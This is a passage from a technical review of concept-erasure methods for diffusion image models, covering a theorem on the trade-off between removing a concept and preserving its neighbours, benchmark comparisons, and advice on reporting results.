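A corollary follows directly. If $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. After the edit, it produces one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so by smoothness its vector has moved at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Some prompts for donkeys have vectors in the same region, and the edit must move those just as far. If a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts have vectors in this region, the vectors for those concepts move at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$ on average.

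The last step needs another assumption, which is stated in the appendix but not in the theorem. $\kappa$ is a share of the horse's region, but the proof needs a share of the prompts for everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows 1,000 other concepts, each with an equal share of those prompts, and seven of them overlap with "horse". Then at most 0.7% of those prompts can lie in the overlap, even if $\kappa$ is 0.81, so the average damage could be far below the theorem's minimum.

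The step from horses to donkeys is also weaker than it looks. If a donkey prompt never produced a horse, an edit can leave its vector unchanged without making the erasure less robust. Smoothness doesn't require that vector to change, so the proof relies on the second assumption, which Wang and colleagues extend to every prompt in the widened region.

That assumption is plausible for edits to shared weights, since UCE's formula moves similar vectors together. It also fits measurements of TRUST, a method that fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target. Erasing "horse" with TRUST moved the vectors for horses by 15.8 on average, those for similar animals by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. But the assumption might not hold for a method that can distinguish a horse prompt from a donkey prompt.

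### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the five targets above and used CLIP to assign each image one of 65 labels. They used both prompts that name the target and indirect prompts built from words that often appear with it in captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for "horse". The table gives averages for eight of the methods. ESD's figure for indirect prompts is calculated from the results for each target.

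| Method | Target gone when named | Target appears with indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

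On average, none of the thirteen methods both removed the target from more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, removing the target from 94.2% of images and keeping 76.4% of the neighbours. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, whose gates are meant to act only on the target, removed it from 99.6% of images and kept 71.9% of the neighbours.

STEREO's damage increased with overlap. It kept 32% of the neighbours of "castle" but only 2% of those of "dog", and the distance it moved the neighbours' vectors grew almost in proportion to $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the theoretical minimum, but the results for "cat" suggest that much of its damage comes from the method rather than the overlap. AdvUnlearn removed cats from every image, with both direct and indirect prompts, yet moved the neighbours' vectors less than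 half as far as STEREO, which left cats in 7% of images.

### Neighbours that are kinds of the target

The neighbours of "dog" in this study are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. Under the rule that Saha and colleagues use, erasing "dog" should remove them too, so STEREO's 2% would be a success. No method can remove every dog and keep labradors.

The same problem affects other targets. Mares cover 78% of the region for "horse", but a mare is a horse. Among animals that aren't horses, donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%, so some of the overlap is between separate concepts. "Castle" is a better test, because palaces and cathedrals aren't castles. For that target, AdvUnlearn removed the castle from every image that named it and kept 83% of the neighbours, while SEOT scored 98% on both removal and retention.

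*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides stronger evidence that overlap causes damage, though it comes from small language models. The paper compares six models trained on the same Wikipedia articles but made to separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees. It then tests three methods of making the models forget biology. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less under the third, where the error bands overlapped.

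The researchers acknowledge that changing the training may also have altered other properties of these models. But the experiment suggests that developers can reduce the conflict by training a model to keep concepts apart, which is hard to do by editing a finished model.

### Where the limit may not apply

The theorem concerns erasure that holds for every possible prompt, including strings an attacker has optimised. It sets no minimum damage for the much weaker goal of stopping ordinary requests for Mickey Mouse from working. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, which uses ordinary prompts for its main erasure score, UCE erased characters almost completely and kept most of their neighbours, though not Minnie.

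An erasure that looks complete with ordinary prompts may fail under attack. Kim and colleagues found that after SalUn erased the tench, the model drew it in none of the images and drew the related concept "freshwater" 96% of the time, compared with 95% for the original model. When they then used CCE, an attack that learns a new word for the target from a few pictures of it, the tench appeared in 91.6% of images.

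When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the theorem allows nearly perfect erasure with little damage. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating $\kappa$ before an edit to find which targets can be erased cleanly. In their results for individual targets on Stable Diffusion v1.4, no method reached both 90% erasure and 80% preservation when $\kappa$ was 0.52 or more. But on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD reached both for "cat" ($\kappa$ = 0.65) and "castle" ($\kappa$ = 0.72). A cut-off found on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

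The measure also fails on FLUX, where the closest available estimate was almost 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots. On this newer architecture, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbours of dogs, cats and castles, but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. The conflict clearly exists on FLUX, but $\kappa$ can't yet predict its severity.

It is less clear whether the theorem covers methods that act at generation time. Wang and colleagues say it does if those methods move the target's vectors as the theorem assumes. SEOT, which changes the encoded prompt, had no measurable effect at the layer where they compared how the other methods moved the vectors. If SEOT can erase a castle without moving the vectors at that layer, at least one assumption fails there, and the theorem sets no minimum for the damage. But acting at generation time doesn't by itself prevent damage, since SLD also does so and lost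 41% of the neighbours.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Semantic Surgery* that their generation-time method is guaranteed to be both complete and precise. The method estimates from the encoded prompt how strongly the target is present, then subtracts the target's direction in proportion. The guarantee assumes that prompts with and without the target get clearly different presence scores, except for a small share $\delta$, which could include every prompt that names a close neighbour. If such prompts make up 1% of those without the target and $\delta$ is 1%, all of them could trigger the removal without violating the assumption. The two theorems are compatible because Xiong and colleagues assume the separation that Wang and colleagues say is often missing.

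### The strongest results on both counts

Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, has some of the best published results for resisting attacks while preserving other concepts. It collects words for harmless things that appear in pictures of the target concept, filters out those too close to the target, and trains the model to preserve the rest.

| Target | Images showing the target after the CCE attack | Related word tested | Original model's success | ReCARE's success |
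|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 11.1% | person | 97% | 94% |
| Van Gogh's style | 6.0% | stars | 89% | 90% |
| Tench | 0.4% | freshwater | 95% | 97% |

This is good evidence that robust erasure doesn't have to destroy everything associated with the target. But in the published example for nudity, the only word tested is "person", which is among the words ReCARE protects.

The scores also depend on the detector. When Kim and colleagues repeated the nudity test with SigLIP instead of CLIP, the original model scored 47%, ReCARE scored 40%, and AdvUnlearn rose from 36% to 80%. AdvUnlearn's result contradicts their statement that the order of the methods stays consistent.

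*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong results on both completeness and precision when erasing 100 celebrities at once. A classifier still recognised the erased celebrities in 3.4% of images, and accuracy on the neighbours the method was meant to preserve was 94.4%.

One method can be both more complete and more precise than another, so the trade-off among current methods doesn't show how much a better method could achieve. When erasing Snoopy, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* removed more of the character than AdaVD did and caused less damage. The result was mixed when Snoopy and Mickey were both erased, because the method removed Mickey less fully than AdaVD did.

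### Comparing methods on a frontier

Wang and colleagues recommend judging a method by its frontier, the best precision it can attain at each level of completeness. A tester finds the frontier by running the method at several strengths, measuring both properties each time, and keeping the settings that no other setting beats on both. The tester can then compare two methods at the same level of completeness.

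Their own experiment mostly tests one setting per method, which isn't enough to trace a frontier. For example, SLD at its strongest preset removed nearly every target and kept 59% of the neighbours, while in Moon and colleagues' benchmark it left the target in 23% of images and kept 85% of the neighbours. The targets also differ, but SLD's strength is adjustable, so either result alone is misleading about the method.

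*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* shows a trade-off between complete and precise erasure at higher erasure weights. Raising the weight from 900 to 1,200 reduced the celebrities' appearances from 3.4% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the neighbours fell from 94.4% to 89.7%. At a weight of 600, both results were worse than at 900.

How informative a frontier is depends on how preservation is measured. *MidSteer* (2026), which steers a model's internal activity during generation, plots results for many steering strengths. Its SDXL charts measure preservation only on unrelated concepts, so they can't show how much erasure harms closely related ones.

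### Combined scores and cut-offs

A developer has to pick one point on the frontier, and a combined score is one way to do it. Lu and colleagues set a precedent in their paper on MACE with the harmonic mean of efficacy $E$, specificity $S$ and generality $G$:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/E + 1/S + 1/G}$$

Efficacy is the share of generated images that omit the target concept when the prompt names it. Generality is the same share when the prompt uses a synonym, and specificity is accuracy on the concepts that should survive. The harmonic mean of the three, like FADE's combined score, is low for both untouched and ruined models.

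The same idea can be applied to Moon and colleagues' overall results with two parts, erasure and precision. In the table below, erasure is 1 minus the ratio of the edited model's target proportion to the original model's, and precision is the retention ratio.

| Method | Erasure | Precision | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 65% | 85% | 0.735 |
| UCE | 61% | 90% | 0.732 |
| AC | 54% | 89% | 0.670 |
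| Receler | 87% | 53% | 0.661 |
| MACE | 77% | 52% | 0.619 |
| ESD | 78% | 44% | 0.562 |
| SA | 73% | 22% | 0.340 |

SLD and UCE are effectively level. If the target appeared in 24.6% of UCE's images instead of 25.0%, UCE would be ahead.

The harmonic mean gives both properties equal weight, which may not suit the developer. With a weight $w$ on erasure, the score becomes

$$H_w = \frac{1}{w/E + (1-w)/R}$$

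where $R$ is the retention ratio. UCE wins if $w$ is below about 0.46, SLD wins from there to about 0.64, and Receler wins above that. No weight makes any of the other four the best choice, because either UCE or Receler beats each of them on both properties.

A cut-off is easier to justify when the developer has a firm requirement. If the target may appear in no more than 10% of images, only Receler qualifies. Receler remains the most precise choice up to a limit of 22%. At 23%, SLD qualifies and keeps far more neighbours, and at 25%, UCE does.

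Developers can also set the cut-off on precision. *Z-Erase* (2026) applies such a rule during training, increasing erasure only while damage to the preserved concepts stays within a set tolerance. Among the seven methods here, SLD is the choice if at least 80% of the neighbours must be kept. If the minimum is 85%, SLD falls just short and UCE is the choice.

The overall averages can still lead to the wrong choice of method for a particular target. The next table applies both rules to each category. Under the 10% rule, the winner is the most precise method that qualifies.

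| Category | Best harmonic mean | Best under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | UCE (0.91) | UCE |
| Celebrities | AC (0.93) | AC |
| Artists' styles | SLD (0.73) | ESD |
| Unsafe content | SLD (0.62) | None qualifies |

Receler is the only method to meet the 10% limit overall, but it isn't the best choice in any single category. For unsafe content, it still leaves the target in 27% of images. UCE is a better starting point for a developer who wants to erase a cartoon character.

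Some combined scores can rank an unedited model above models that have had a concept erased. Kim and colleagues' RATIO is the area of a triangle on a chart whose three axes are resistance to attack, general quality and preservation of a related concept. If the axes are evenly spaced and the three scores are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the area is proportional to $ab + bc + ca$, so a model with no resistance can still score well from the other two. For nudity, the unedited model scores 0.56, higher than eight of the nine earlier erasure methods and equal to the ninth.

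### What a sound report contains

A sound report gives separate scores for completeness and precision, so readers can apply their own weights and cut-offs. It also gives the original model's score on each test.

The list of neighbours should include a result for each one and mark any that are kinds of the target. If the target is "dog", for example, readers can then decide whether losing "labrador" counts as damage or as successful erasure.

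The report should also state the erasure strength and, if it is adjustable, include results for several settings. Wybitul and colleagues, for example, ran four to six settings of each method on their language models, with five random seeds per setting. They measured changes from each model's own baseline and compared the models at a fixed level of forgetting.

Error bars should cover the choice of targets as well as the random seeds. UCE kept 88.6% of the neighbours in Wang and colleagues' test, but the standard deviation across the five targets was 25.1 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 11. Its lead of 3.5 points over SEOT could easily disappear with five different targets.
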